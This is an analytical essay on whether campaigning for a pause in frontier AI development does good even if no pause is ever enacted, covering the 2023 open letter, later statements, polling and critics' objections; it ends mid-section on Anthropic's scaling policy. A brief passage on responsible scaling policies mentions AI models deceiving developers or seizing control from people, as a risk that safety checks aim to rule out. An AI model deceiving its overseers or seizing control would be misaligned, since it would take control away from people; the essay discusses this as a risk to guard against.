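# Is Campaigning for an AI Pause Worthwhile If No Pause Is Ever Enacted?

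## The demand for a pause and what has come of it

Pause advocacy is public campaigning for a halt to the development of the most capable AI systems, through open letters, protests, lobbying and media work. It began growing quickly in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, asked AI companies to stop training their biggest models for six months. No company did, and no government has required them to. The campaigning has still grown, and many campaigners argue that it does good even if a pause never comes, while critics argue that it does harm.

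Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, along with those that companies are building to surpass them. GPT-4, the OpenAI model that prompted the 2023 letter, was frontier AI then but is far behind now. A pause is a binding stop to the development of more capable frontier AI, either for a fixed time or until it is judged safe. A conditional pause takes effect only when tests show that a system has reached a set level of danger. A slowdown reduces the pace of development without stopping it. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports a small example from 2026, when the AI company Anthropic delayed training its next model by six weeks. The delay was voluntary, and the company decides when work resumes.

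The last term is the Overton window, named after the American policy analyst Joseph Overton. It is the range of policies a politician can support at a given time without seeming extreme. Holly Elmore, who leads the American branch of the campaign group PauseAI, bases much of her case for advocacy on the hope of shifting the window.

### The letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause had to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers. If the labs could not arrange that quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. Labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, and independent auditors would check compliance with them. The letter also called for other government measures, including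 dedicated regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm caused by AI and public funding for safety research. Governments could adopt all these measures without a pause, which is one reason why the letter's failure to secure one does not settle whether it was worth writing.

The Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a pause drew 31,810 signatures, including those of the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari, according to *FLI open letter*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Most of the large American news organisations covered it, as did the BBC. Some readers thought the institute wanted all AI work stopped, and it soon corrected them. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that ordinary research and products already on the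 market could continue.

When the six months ran out, the institute conceded in *Our Pause Letter, Six Months Later* that the pause had "never materialized" and that competition between the companies had, if anything, become fiercer. Anthony Aguirre, who organised the letter, wrote much the same a year on.

Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who was then the institute's president, told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, that he had never expected an immediate pause. He said the "key goal" had been to legitimise a worry that people were keeping to themselves for fear of looking like Luddites, and to let them ask openly whether AI should go on at full speed. Tegmark gave this account after the deadline had passed, when he had an obvious reason to look for some success. The letter reads as a real request for a six-month pause, but he could have wanted one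 without expecting it.

The organisers have since claimed that the letter achieved a good deal. Tegmark credited it with bringing about hearings in the US Senate and making politicians comfortable asking about the subject. In its newsletter, the institute credited it with "kickstarting the conversation" about existential risk, the risk that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024) lists what governments did in the twelve months after the letter: President Biden's executive order on AI, the Bletchley Declaration that 28 countries signed at a British summit, and the European Parliament's vote for the EU AI Act. Aguirre did not quite say that the letter had caused them.

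That caution is right, because the record mainly establishes the order of events. The letter almost certainly caused the press coverage, which was about the letter itself. Hearings followed, as did a one-sentence statement in May 2023 from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it. But ChatGPT had reached the public only four months before the letter and GPT-4 about a week before it, and senators might well have called hearings over those alone. The European Commission had already proposed its AI Act in 2021. Nobody can know what would have happened without the letter, and the case for its influence is weaker for the hearings than for the press coverage, and weaker still for legislation.

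Claims that the letter did damage have the same weakness, because they too, like Tegmark's, are the impressions of well-placed observers. In Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't*, Reid Hoffman, co-founder of the AI company Inflection, said the letter's authors had lost credibility with the developers they needed to persuade ("It hurts the cause"). Some scholars of AI ethics accused the signatories of hyping the technology. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger on AI, was glad of the letter in 2023 but called that reaction a mistake two and a half years later, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. He says opponents have used the letter ever since to mock anyone who warns about future AI, on the assumption that every such person wanted that pause.

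### What kind of pause?

In September 2023 Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism organised a written debate about pausing AI on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, who try to work out where effort and money do the most good. Eleven people agreed to take part, two of them anonymously. The debate was planned to open with posts by David Manheim on how a pause might work, Nora Belrose on its dangers and Thomas Larsen on a concrete policy, followed by one post each day. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, was unimpressed by the level of exchange, and wrote in his summary that "Most people posted their manifesto and went home."

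In Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, Alexander observed that the organisers could not find anyone to defend the six-month pause itself, although many of the participants had signed the letter. He thought people had signed to support one of the positions that the pause was a compromise between. There were strong objections to the literal proposal. Companies would probably need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway, so the pause might stop nothing. There was also the "compute overhang" argument, that chips would keep improving during the pause and companies could use all the improvement at once when it ended. AI would then advance in one jump instead of in steps, which are safer because researchers can find the faults in each model before the next arrives. And the companies most concerned with safety would be the most likely to comply, so they would lose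 ground to the rest. The one real benefit was six more months to learn how to control AI, but that time would be more useful later, when researchers had more advanced models to study.

Participants instead defended other kinds of stop. One anonymous contributor, a researcher at a major AI lab, argued for conditional pauses. Alexander grouped this with the idea of a "surgical" pause, which begins just before AI becomes dangerous and lasts about as long as the careful developers' lead over the careless ones. Manheim and Larsen wanted a halt tied to regulation, with an agency to vet new frontier models much as the US Food and Drug Administration vets medicines. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wanted a total stop, and Belrose wanted none.

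Most of this discussion concerned whether a pause would be good policy. Among the contributors, mainly Elmore addressed the separate question of whether it is good to campaign for one. Alexander's finding makes that question more pressing. If hardly anyone who signed the call for a six-month pause wanted a six-month pause, they signed for some other reason.

Several organisations now do that job full time, and they differ in what they want:

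- PauseAI, which began in the Netherlands in 2023, holds protests and lobbies in several countries for an international pause.
- StopAI, a Californian group, wants a permanent ban on AI that surpasses humans and has used civil disobedience, including blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices.
- ControlAI, based in London, briefs legislators one by one and asks them to support binding rules against superintelligence.
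- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, spent some two decades on technical research before it turned to calling for an international halt.

### The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute followed its 2023 letter with a much shorter text. The *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", which it defines as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition should not be lifted until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence will be developed safely and kept under control, and the public strongly supports it. The target is narrower than in 2023, when the letter covered anything beyond GPT-4, and the duration is open-ended.

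More than 800 prominent people had signed by the day of release, according to Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025). The institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), listed Bengio and his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton alongside Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, a papal adviser on AI, and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. A later count on the Future of Life Institute's website was 134,015.

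In a poll that accompanied the statement, 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% favoured the present unregulated course. Tegmark used the 5% figure to say that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", which counts everyone without an opinion as an opponent.

The sharpest criticism came from Dean Ball, a policy writer who had worked on AI in the Trump White House. According to thezvi, Ball called the statement counterproductive. He argued that turning it into policy would require some form of global enforcement, and that a body with that much power would be worse than the danger it was meant to prevent. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, agreed and called it a "Stop AI" letter. Alexander answered that people may declare a shared value first and work out the plan later, since the declaration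 shows each of them that the others care. Tegmark drew a comparison with child labour, which reformers wanted to ban before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that a ban on child labour is far easier to carry out.

Ball also said that he objected to the "until proven safe" clause because he could not see how existing research would continue under it, and that he would not have protested a flat statement that nobody should ever build superintelligence. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed, and who supposed that the drafters had included the clause as a concession to people like Ball. Russell told the press that the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". Supporters and opponents disagree so much about what the words commit anyone to that a count of signatures is weak evidence of support for any particular law.

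### Where matters stand in December 2026

The demand reached Congress in September 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the most advanced development until a new federal department had written safety rules. The bill is unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). In the same week, 22 countries adopted a declaration that AI must stay under human control, while President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it. In response, Aguirre's *Statement* (2026) asked every country for licensing, liability and a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, especially AI that improves itself.

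The street campaign has grown too. PauseAI's first British protest, in 2023, consisted of two people outside Google DeepMind's London office. Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, reported that tens of thousands signed up within days in September 2026. The sign-ups followed news of AI agents hacking companies and a widely reported warning of human extinction. These events seem to have drawn more people in a fortnight than three years of protest had, although there had to be a group for them to join. At a *New York Times* DealBook panel in November, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called for a pause in frontier training. Constantin (2026), in *DealBook AGI panel*, reported the neurotechnology entrepreneur Max Hodak's objection that a ban would take "an exhaustive surveillance state". Even the heads of the leading AI companies now ask for limits of some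 kind, but eleven weeks after the first of their autumn appeals, VandeHei and Allen could find no new laws and no real enforcement.

### The question made precise

If none of this ever leads to a pause, the main benefit that campaigners hope for disappears, and so do many of the objections from the 2023 debate. A pause that never happens can't create a compute overhang, lose a lead to China, or require a surveillance state to enforce it. The campaigning would still affect the prospects of other safety measures, norms about what it is acceptable for developers to do, and how companies behave. Advocacy is worthwhile only if those side effects are good on balance.

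An invented example shows how the balance works. Say that a moderate safety law, one requiring outside audits of frontier AI, has a 30% chance of passing if nobody campaigns for a pause. Campaigning has one of two effects. Either it makes the law look like a sensible compromise, and the chance rises to 33%, or it makes the whole subject look extreme, and the chance falls to 28%. Let *p* be the probability that the effect is the helpful one. The law's overall chance of passing, in percent, is then

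33*p* + 28(1 − *p*) = 28 + 5*p*,

which equals 30 when *p* is 0.4. So advocacy breaks even when the helpful effect has a 40% probability. The figure is below one half because there are three points to gain and only two to lose. Swap the sizes, so that campaigning adds two points or costs three, and the break-even probability becomes 60%. At even odds the original numbers favour campaigning, but only by half a percentage point.

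The example is simpler than real cases. It leaves out the time and money that campaigners could have spent elsewhere, and it treats the law as fixed when campaigning might also change what is in it. But it shows that an advocate and a critic could agree on how likely a backlash is and still reach opposite conclusions, because they disagree about how much harm it would do.

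## Why advocates say the demand helps even without a pause

Holly Elmore made the fullest case for pause advocacy in the September 2023 debate. She wants a worldwide, indefinite pause and thinks one is achievable, but most of the benefits she listed don't depend on getting it. People worried about AI had sought change almost entirely by working within companies and government, an approach called the inside game. Elmore thought they had neglected the outside game, putting public pressure on those institutions, and that even a modest effort there could achieve a lot.

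### How asking for a pause could bring something else

Elmore's best-known argument concerns the Overton window. Politicians will think licensing extreme if it is the most drastic idea they have heard, but it looks like a compromise next to a demand for a complete stop. The hope is for a positive radical flank effect, in which a movement's radicals increase support for its moderates, though radicals can also reduce that support. The argument works only if politicians distinguish licensing from a pause. It would be a sign of failure if legislators who had backed a modest bill dropped it once a pause bill appeared. Elmore also saw a benefit in the delay that ordinary regulation causes. American federal agencies take 3.4 years on average to complete the legally required environmental assessments for some large projects, and she thought a few extra years would be a "godsend" for AI safety.

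Elmore also wants to shift the burden of proof. A company may now build what it likes unless somebody shows that it is dangerous, and she wants the company to have to show first that it is safe. Campaigning can change what people expect of companies, but the burden won't move until some authority can refuse permission, however long companies' safety reports become. It is also unclear how much proof would be enough. In *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy* (2023), Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, pointed out that no system will ever have zero risk. Elmore answered that most people are cautious when the stakes are this high, which suggests a strict standard but leaves it undefined.

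Advocates also hope to make not building the technology the starting point for discussion. People usually mind a loss more than they value an equal gain, so those who take advanced AI for granted see a restriction as a loss, while those who start from a world without it see each new system as a gamble they could decline. Campaigners therefore have to reach people before they come to rely on AI, and Elmore warned that society was becoming "entangled" with it. Growing opposition to restrictions among regular users would work against her campaign. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) found in a 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans that those with more exposure to AI were less keen on slowing it down. But this may be because people who already liked AI used it more.

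Outside pressure could also strengthen people working in or with AI companies. Elmore gave the example of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that needed the companies' permission to test frontier models. With enough public anger, she argued, companies would beg for such tests to placate the public. This requires good test results to reduce the pressure, and since they would not satisfy PauseAI, they would have to satisfy the wider public. Elmore admitted that companies might instead respond to protests by cutting off outside testers, in which case the argument would fail.

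Her last argument is that companies may adopt safeguards to protect their image and please regulators. This requires customers, staff or officials who care about safety and can tell a real safeguard from a cosmetic one. If companies abandon their promises as soon as they become expensive, that would be evidence against the argument. The arguments about image and insider leverage are the two that don't depend on a new law, so they matter most if legislatures do nothing.

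Miles left the conversation persuaded that pausing was better than not pausing, but not that *advocating* a pause was better than not advocating one. Politics seemed to him so chaotic that he could not tell whether a campaign would help or backfire. Elmore said that one of her co-organisers was unsure that a pause was good, but more confident that calling for one was.

### The animal-welfare comparison and the risk of politicization

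Much of Elmore's confidence comes from her earlier work in animal advocacy. The Humane League negotiates welfare commitments with food companies but also protests against them, while more radical groups such as Direct Action Everywhere break into farms at night and film the conditions. Companies sign commitments partly because refusing would be worse for them. Elmore noted that the Good Food Institute could praise the meat producer Tyson Foods for investing in a start-up growing meat without slaughter while the Humane League attacked Tyson on social media, without either group seeming to spoil the other's work.

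Others with experience of animal campaigns remembered it differently. One campaigner against fur farming said that when the subject came up, acquaintances often objected to activists who threw paint on coats and released animals, which the campaigner's organisation had never done. The industries also differ, because a food company that changes the kind of eggs it sells can pass on some of the cost and keep selling eggs, whereas an AI company that accepts a serious restriction may fall behind its rivals within months. The comparison therefore fits cheap safeguards, such as outside testing, better than anything that slows a company down. AI should be the easier cause in one respect, since campaigners can appeal to people's wish to stay alive without asking them to care about another species.

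Elmore worried most about politicization. She imagined Donald Trump saying that he wanted to "Pause AI", after which people would associate the phrase with his party and his opponents would drift towards supporting faster development. Her remedy was a coalition too broad to be easily identified with one party. She also thought AI would become a partisan issue whether or not campaigners got involved. Even if she is right, campaigners could still affect how soon that happens and which safety proposals suffer.

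### The argument from honesty

Another argument for demanding a halt does not depend on consequences in the same way. In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023), Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture described reasoning they kept hearing from people in AI safety. These people said it would be best if progress towards human-level AI stopped, but they kept quiet because they thought a stop was infeasible and that they would lose influence over feasible things by asking for one. Leahy and Alfour called this lying, even when every statement was true, because it predictably left others with a false belief.

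Leahy and Alfour also thought staying silent was bad strategy. People kept telling them that most of the AI safety community did not want a stop, and they blamed the silence of those who did. Each person who stays silent makes the view look rarer, which makes it harder for the next person to express. They wrote that anyone who felt trapped by the Overton window was helping to hold it in place. Their evidence came mostly from private conversations, which outsiders cannot check.

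The replies to Leahy and Gabe were fairly hostile. One reader gave the example of someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour but campaigns for $15 because it could pass. That isn't dishonest unless the campaigner hides the preference for $20. Another suspected that many of the people accused did not privately favour a stop, and feared that Leahy and Gabe would treat ordinary disagreement as concealment. Both objections are sound, but anyone who does think that development should stop should still say so when a legislator asks, whether or not a pause ever comes.

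It is hard to reconcile with Elmore's case, though. Her arguments about the Overton window apply equally to a campaigner who doubts that a pause is wise but calls for one because of the campaign's side effects. By Leahy and Alfour's standard, that campaigner is misleading people. In jacobjacob's dialogue, Miles said it felt "almost dishonest" to shout for a policy that he thought had at least a 20% chance of making things worse. Elmore replied that audiences take from a slogan that AI is dangerous and that there is a solution that doesn't involve building it, rather than a detailed policy.

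### If only a halt would be enough

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, would not sign the 2023 letter because he thought it asked for too little. In *Time* magazine that March he called for an indefinite worldwide shutdown of large training runs, with states enforcing it by military force if necessary. In 2025 he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title summarizes their view.

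The value of the side effects Elmore describes, such as licensing, monitoring and better company safeguards, is roughly *d* × *r*, where *d* is the probability of catastrophe if no halt comes and *r* is the share of that risk the side effects remove. If *r* is a tenth, they add two percentage points of safety when *d* is 20%, and nine and a half when *d* is 95%. Extreme pessimism about AI therefore does not by itself make side effects worthless, and can make them worth more. The disagreement is over *r*. Yudkowsky believes it is close to zero, and if MIRI is right that everyone dies without a halt, the side effects achieve very little.

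MIRI mostly rejects the question. It campaigns for a halt because it thinks one is possible, though unlikely, and that nothing else will be enough. It isn't campaigning in the hope of milder laws, and it expects ordinary political bargaining to weaken safety bills into compromises that don't work. That is a reasonable way to decide what to do while nobody knows whether a halt will come. But if it never comes, the only benefits left on MIRI's view are having told the truth and perhaps some extra time. Elmore wrote in 2023 that there were "other paths to victory", and Leahy and Alfour put the danger at "more than a 10% chance" of everyone dying, so they can give more weight to the campaign's side effects than MIRI does.

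### Public support for a pause

Elmore's case assumes a sympathetic public, since politicians and companies have little reason to fear an unpopular campaign. Polls from 2023 supported that assumption. Within two weeks of the letter, YouGov (2023) told 20,810 American adults that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause because of "profound risks to society and humanity". It then asked whether they supported or opposed "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development", and 69% supported it while 13% opposed it. Other YouGov polling that week, which tried several wordings, found 58% to 61% support, and the research group Rethink Priorities found 51% when it repeated the polling.

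YouGov's large poll gave only the signatories' reasons. To see how much that mattered, Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, put the same question to 1,099 adults in mid-2023, along with a version written from the critics' point of view. Support was 69.1% with the original wording and 65.9% with the critics'. In the same survey, the 2023 supplement to the AIMS project, 63% supported banning AI smarter than humans and 71% agreed with the statement "I support public campaigns to slow down AI development". Agree-or-disagree statements tend to overstate support because some people agree with almost anything, but that cannot explain much of the result. Bullock and colleagues, who used the same data, report average answers to two opposite statements about government rules that slow AI down. On average, people disagreed with one about as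 strongly as they agreed with the other.

Support looked about the same two years later. In Verasight's summer 2025 poll of 1,509 adults, *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*, 67% favoured a temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks "until stronger regulations are in place", and 16% opposed it. The poll that the Future of Life Institute (2025) released with its statement had a similar figure, 64%, although the institute was campaigning for a halt.

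The 2026 polls are mostly about the pace of AI development. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63% held that view in February, and YouGov (2026) found 71% in May. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) covers the most recent large survey, run in late September by AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research centre NORC. Of the 2,140 adults surveyed, 64% said AI was developing too quickly, a quarter thought the pace was about right and 8% wanted it faster. In the 2023 AIMS survey, only 49% thought AI was moving too fast. Both Pew and AIMS let people answer that they were not sure, so the rise from 49% to 63% is probably real. Still, thinking AI is moving too fast is a much weaker opinion than wanting it to stop.

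Nearly all these questions leave out the possible downsides of a pause. When Fox News asked voters in December 2025 to choose between careful development and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China, 8 in 10 chose careful development. When Public First, a British polling firm, offered Americans a similar choice but added that responsible development might mean China taking the lead, 43% prioritized staying at the frontier and 35% prioritized responsibility. More people also thought a ban on new AI research was a bad idea than a good one. Opponents of a real pause bill would talk about China constantly, so support that starts near two-thirds would fall during a hard campaign.

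Polls also show signs of the politicization that Elmore feared, but with the parties reversed. In the AP-NORC poll that Labow described, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was moving too fast, a gap of 22 points. In YouGov's poll at the turn of June, the gap was 5 points, 71% against 66%. The two pollsters worded the question differently, which may explain part of the change. Bullock and colleagues also found in 2023 that conservatives were somewhat more inclined to support bans on advanced AI. A majority of Republicans still think AI is moving too fast, and 39% of adults in AP-NORC's poll trusted neither party to handle it well, so the issue does not yet belong to either party.

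### Support and salience

Salience is how much an issue matters to people when they vote or act, not which side they take. A politician can safely ignore two-thirds of the public if they all vote on grocery prices, but not 5% who will change their vote over AI. Elmore recalled that when she began organising, AI safety experts in Berkeley objected to her polls on these grounds.

Asking people whether an issue is important doesn't measure salience well. In 2023, 72% of the people Anthis and colleagues surveyed agreed that AI safety was "one of the most important issues in the world today", but Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) ranked AI 29th out of 39 issues. However, AI had risen more than any other issue over the previous year, so the experts' objection is weaker than it was.

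The concern behind that rise is mostly about jobs. In a March 2026 Blue Rose Research poll, 79% of respondents worried that the government had no plan to protect workers from job losses due to AI, and 56% worried that they or a relative would lose a job to it within a year. These people might welcome a pause, but job guarantees or a tax on AI companies might satisfy them equally, and neither makes AI safer. Other issues also still decided most votes in November 2026. According to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about 4 in 10 voters named the economy as the country's most important issue and about 3 in 10 named the state of democracy, leaving roughly 3 in 10 for everything else combined.

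### Did campaign events move opinion?

Since 18 April 2024, Jones (2026), in *Support for AI Development*, has asked 11 Americans a day how far they agree with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence". Jason Jones, a sociologist at Stony Brook University who pays for the survey himself, scores the answers from −3 to +3. The average fell from 0.99 over the first 30 days to 0.46 over the last 30, ending in May 2026. Respondents still mildly favoured further development on average, and Jones concluded that there was not yet any desire for a pause. The polls above suggest otherwise. Many people probably want AI development to continue but also want somebody to slow it down.

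In Jones's best fit, support rose by about 0.4 points a year until 18 April 2025, give or take a few weeks, and then fell by about one point a year. Neither of the campaign's two largest efforts coincided with that change. The pause letter came out a year before the survey began, and the *Statement on Superintelligence* came out six months after support had started to fall.

This doesn't prove that the statement had no effect, because the survey could easily miss one. Jones's comparison of men and women implies that individual answers have a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. The survey covers around 330 people a month, so comparing the months before and after an event would reliably detect its effect only if the average moved by about a quarter of a point. That is nearly half of the two-year fall, and few news events change opinion so much. Respondents' written reasons are more informative.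 The odds that an answer mentioned water or electricity rose more than sixfold each year, which suggests that people were thinking about data centres, whereas pause campaigners have mostly talked about extinction.

### Has the window moved?

In June 2026, Elmore argued in *Overton window shift amnesia* that pausing AI was "zooming through the Overton window" and that hardly anybody noticed. She explains that people remember their past opinions relative to the norms of the time. Someone who sees themselves as a bit more progressive than average assumes they always supported gay marriage, even if they were uncomfortable with it in 2000. If she is right about memory, campaigners' recollections of how hopeless things were in 2023 also deserve some suspicion, and records made at the time are better evidence. Those records show majority support for a pause from the beginning, so any movement must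 be in how much people care or in what politicians and officials will say. Elmore gives four examples of movement.

Elmore's first claim is that Americans now rank "AI danger" above abortion and guns. This closely matches Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds*, which reported that AI had passed both in Blue Rose's rankings. But those rankings listed AI in general, not its dangers, and it was still 29th. Abortion had also become much easier to overtake. In AP-NORC's *2026* (2025), a survey of what the public wanted the government to work on, the share naming abortion or women's rights fell from 16% to 4% in a year. AI did become more salient, but less than Elmore's comparison implies.

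She then cites Mitt Romney, the former senator and presidential candidate, who she says had that week called the risk of extinction from AI "our highest and most urgent national priority". That is a striking statement from a Republican of his standing, but he is not a convert. As Elmore mentions, he wrote a bill on AI safety in 2024, while still in the Senate. He also no longer has to win elections, so he risked little by saying it.

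Her third example is that the White House had just used export controls to cut off access to Claude Fable, Anthropic's most advanced model at the time. She called this "a partial pause in one swoop". It is evidence against the experts who had told her that governments could not restrain the industry. But an order about who may use a model is not a pause, because the company can still train the next one, and by November Anthropic had a newer version of Fable on general release. Governments also have reasons to control exports that are unrelated to safety campaigns.

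The last concerns David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, who in 2025 had wanted to "let the private sector cook". According to Elmore, Sacks wrote "Yes" when sharing a newspaper article which argued that if the AI companies' own warnings were true, development should stop at once and any other response would be "monstrous". But the article's claim is conditional, so someone who thinks the warnings are false can agree with it and use it to suggest that the executives who issue them don't mean what they say.

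## Why critics say the demand does harm

Most critics in the September 2023 debate objected to a pause itself rather than to campaigning for one. Two contributors described harms that could occur only if a pause were enacted. Nora Belrose argued that a pause would leave safety researchers testing their ideas on GPT-4 or weaker models, and that after ten years the compute overhang would be about sixteenfold. Matthew Barnett worried that an indefinite pause would need a world authority strong enough to become a permanent tyranny.

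A small part of Belrose's case applies even if no pause is enacted. She predicted that the decision to lift a pause would turn into a culture war, with the public understanding neither side's arguments, and a loud campaign could start that culture war without winning a pause. Companies that fear a ban might also rush to train models before it takes effect, though so far they have had little reason to expect one.

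### What public pressure does to safety work

The fullest case against the campaigning itself came from the anonymous researcher at a major AI lab who preferred a conditional pause. The researcher did not object to lobbying AI companies or policymakers, which seemed to be working. Company heads had signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, and Britain had set up a government taskforce on frontier AI. Appeals to the public usually fail because they reach too few people, but the researcher was more worried about what would happen if they succeeded.

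The researcher conceded that success would have one great benefit: public pressure gets more done in governments, in companies and among researchers. The researcher also warned readers not to judge by the length of the list of drawbacks that followed.

The first drawback was a loss of nuance. A public campaign can get across only about five words, too few to explain a conditional pause, so people would demand an unconditional one. The researcher thought that clearly worse, since it would come too early to help safety research much. Elmore thought "Pause AI" was a clear request and hard to misinterpret harmfully, but the researcher replied that she was drastically underestimating people's ability to misread. Her stronger answer is that campaigners on the outside can make a blunt demand while others on the inside negotiate something subtler. The researcher agreed that this had worked for other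 causes, but only where the right policy was fairly obvious, which it isn't in AI safety. If no pause ever comes, though, the crudeness of the slogan matters less than the quality of whatever laws pass instead, and the people who draft those laws can include the detail that a slogan leaves out.

The researcher's deciding objection is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being useful once people aim at it. The researcher expected companies under public pressure to do safety work that looks good to the public. But the most valuable work is technical and hard to explain, and the researcher believed that the best of it happens inside the companies. In the worst case, compliance and public relations departments would replace the safety teams. Elmore also expects companies to protect their image, but counts that as a benefit. The two disagree about whether the public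 will reward the right things.

Governments could make the same mistake. The researcher gave examples from environmentalism, where public pressure has led to bans on plastic straws and opposition to nuclear power. In AI, the public might turn against reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains models on people's ratings of their answers. If regulators then made the method burdensome, companies might switch to letting AI systems improve themselves, which the researcher thought much more dangerous. The AI example is hypothetical, and the researcher was "very uncertain" how large this effect would be.

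The last two drawbacks were controversy and deadlock. Legislators can often compromise on a bill that gets little public attention, but compromise is much harder once the issue is well known and divisive. Elmore thinks AI will become divisive anyway, but the researcher had not seen a good argument for that. California and New York have both passed laws on frontier AI since then, so any deadlock is far from complete, although the laws might have been stronger if fewer people had fought over them.

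### Credibility and access

The people whom Leahy and Gabe criticised were keeping quiet to protect their influence. In an online discussion of why so few AI safety people support PauseAI, one participant explained how speaking up might reduce that influence. If someone says they want a pause but will negotiate, opponents can quote it against them. Even if a bill only requires companies to report on their safety work, opponents can say that its supporters want to destroy America's technological lead or bomb data centres.

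The participant's example was SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that failed in 2024 after a campaign in which, the participant said, opponents lied a great deal. But the bill contained no pause. If opponents will call a moderate bill extreme whatever its supporters say, avoiding the word "pause" offers limited protection. Another participant replied that the movement had settled on one position, basic transparency, and that having no other proposals ready was a failure.

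Critics also complain about protesters' manners. One critic on the EA Forum objected to a video of protesters chanting that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic were "reckless", because the chanting seemed juvenile and unlikely to build bridges. Campaigners can evidently also lose credibility over things they never said. The same critic had accused PauseAI of calling executives evil, but admitted to possibly misremembering when someone pointed out that the video showed no such thing.

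Elmore answers worries about access with the same division of labour between insiders and protesters. That protects moderates who have never called for a pause but not those who signed the 2023 letter, and it is hard to reconcile with the argument from honesty. The campaign also risks losing the companies' goodwill. PauseAI wants even the more careful companies to stop, whether or not their rivals do, and many people in AI safety oppose that because it would leave AI development to careless companies. The anonymous researcher was relieved when protesters turned to Meta after previously going to the companies most concerned with safety.

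### The insider alternative

The critics of 2023 proposed responsible scaling policies (RSPs) as an alternative. In an RSP, a company publicly states which safeguards its AI systems require, depending on their capabilities. Anthropic published the first one the same month as the debate. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft it, called RSPs "pauses done right". He argued that anyone who wants a pause must have a condition in mind for ending it, and should campaign to put that condition into RSPs.

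Under Hubinger's plan, companies would promise to stop building larger models when tests found certain dangerous capabilities, and to continue only after meeting a set safety standard. Governments would then make the promises compulsory, which is easier when most of an industry has already agreed. If models eventually became able to seize control from people, a company would have to understand its model's inner workings well enough to rule out deception before it could continue. Hubinger expected companies to accept all this because the strictest conditions would not affect them until later.

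Holden Karnofsky wrote in 2023 that if it were up to him the world would pause at once, but he feared that campaigning would produce something worse than a proper pause. It might lead to a ban in only some countries, or to badly aimed rules that restricted the release of models but not their training. Such rules could be adopted even if no pause is ever enacted. Karnofsky thought responsible scaling policies (RSPs) could attract a wider coalition, including people who considered the danger remote. He had helped METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, to develop the idea of RSPs. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in the company through her.

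Neither man wanted the campaigners to stop. Hubinger thought pause advocacy was building useful public support, and complained mainly that it lacked a concrete policy. Karnofsky thought somebody should try it, partly to find out whether the public could be mobilised. But a reader of Hubinger's essay argued that under the alternative, a company that paused until it considered its own models safe would face the same competition as before. It would therefore have the same reasons to keep going, or to resume too soon.

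### What became of Anthropic's promise

PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment, which said that Anthropic's system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

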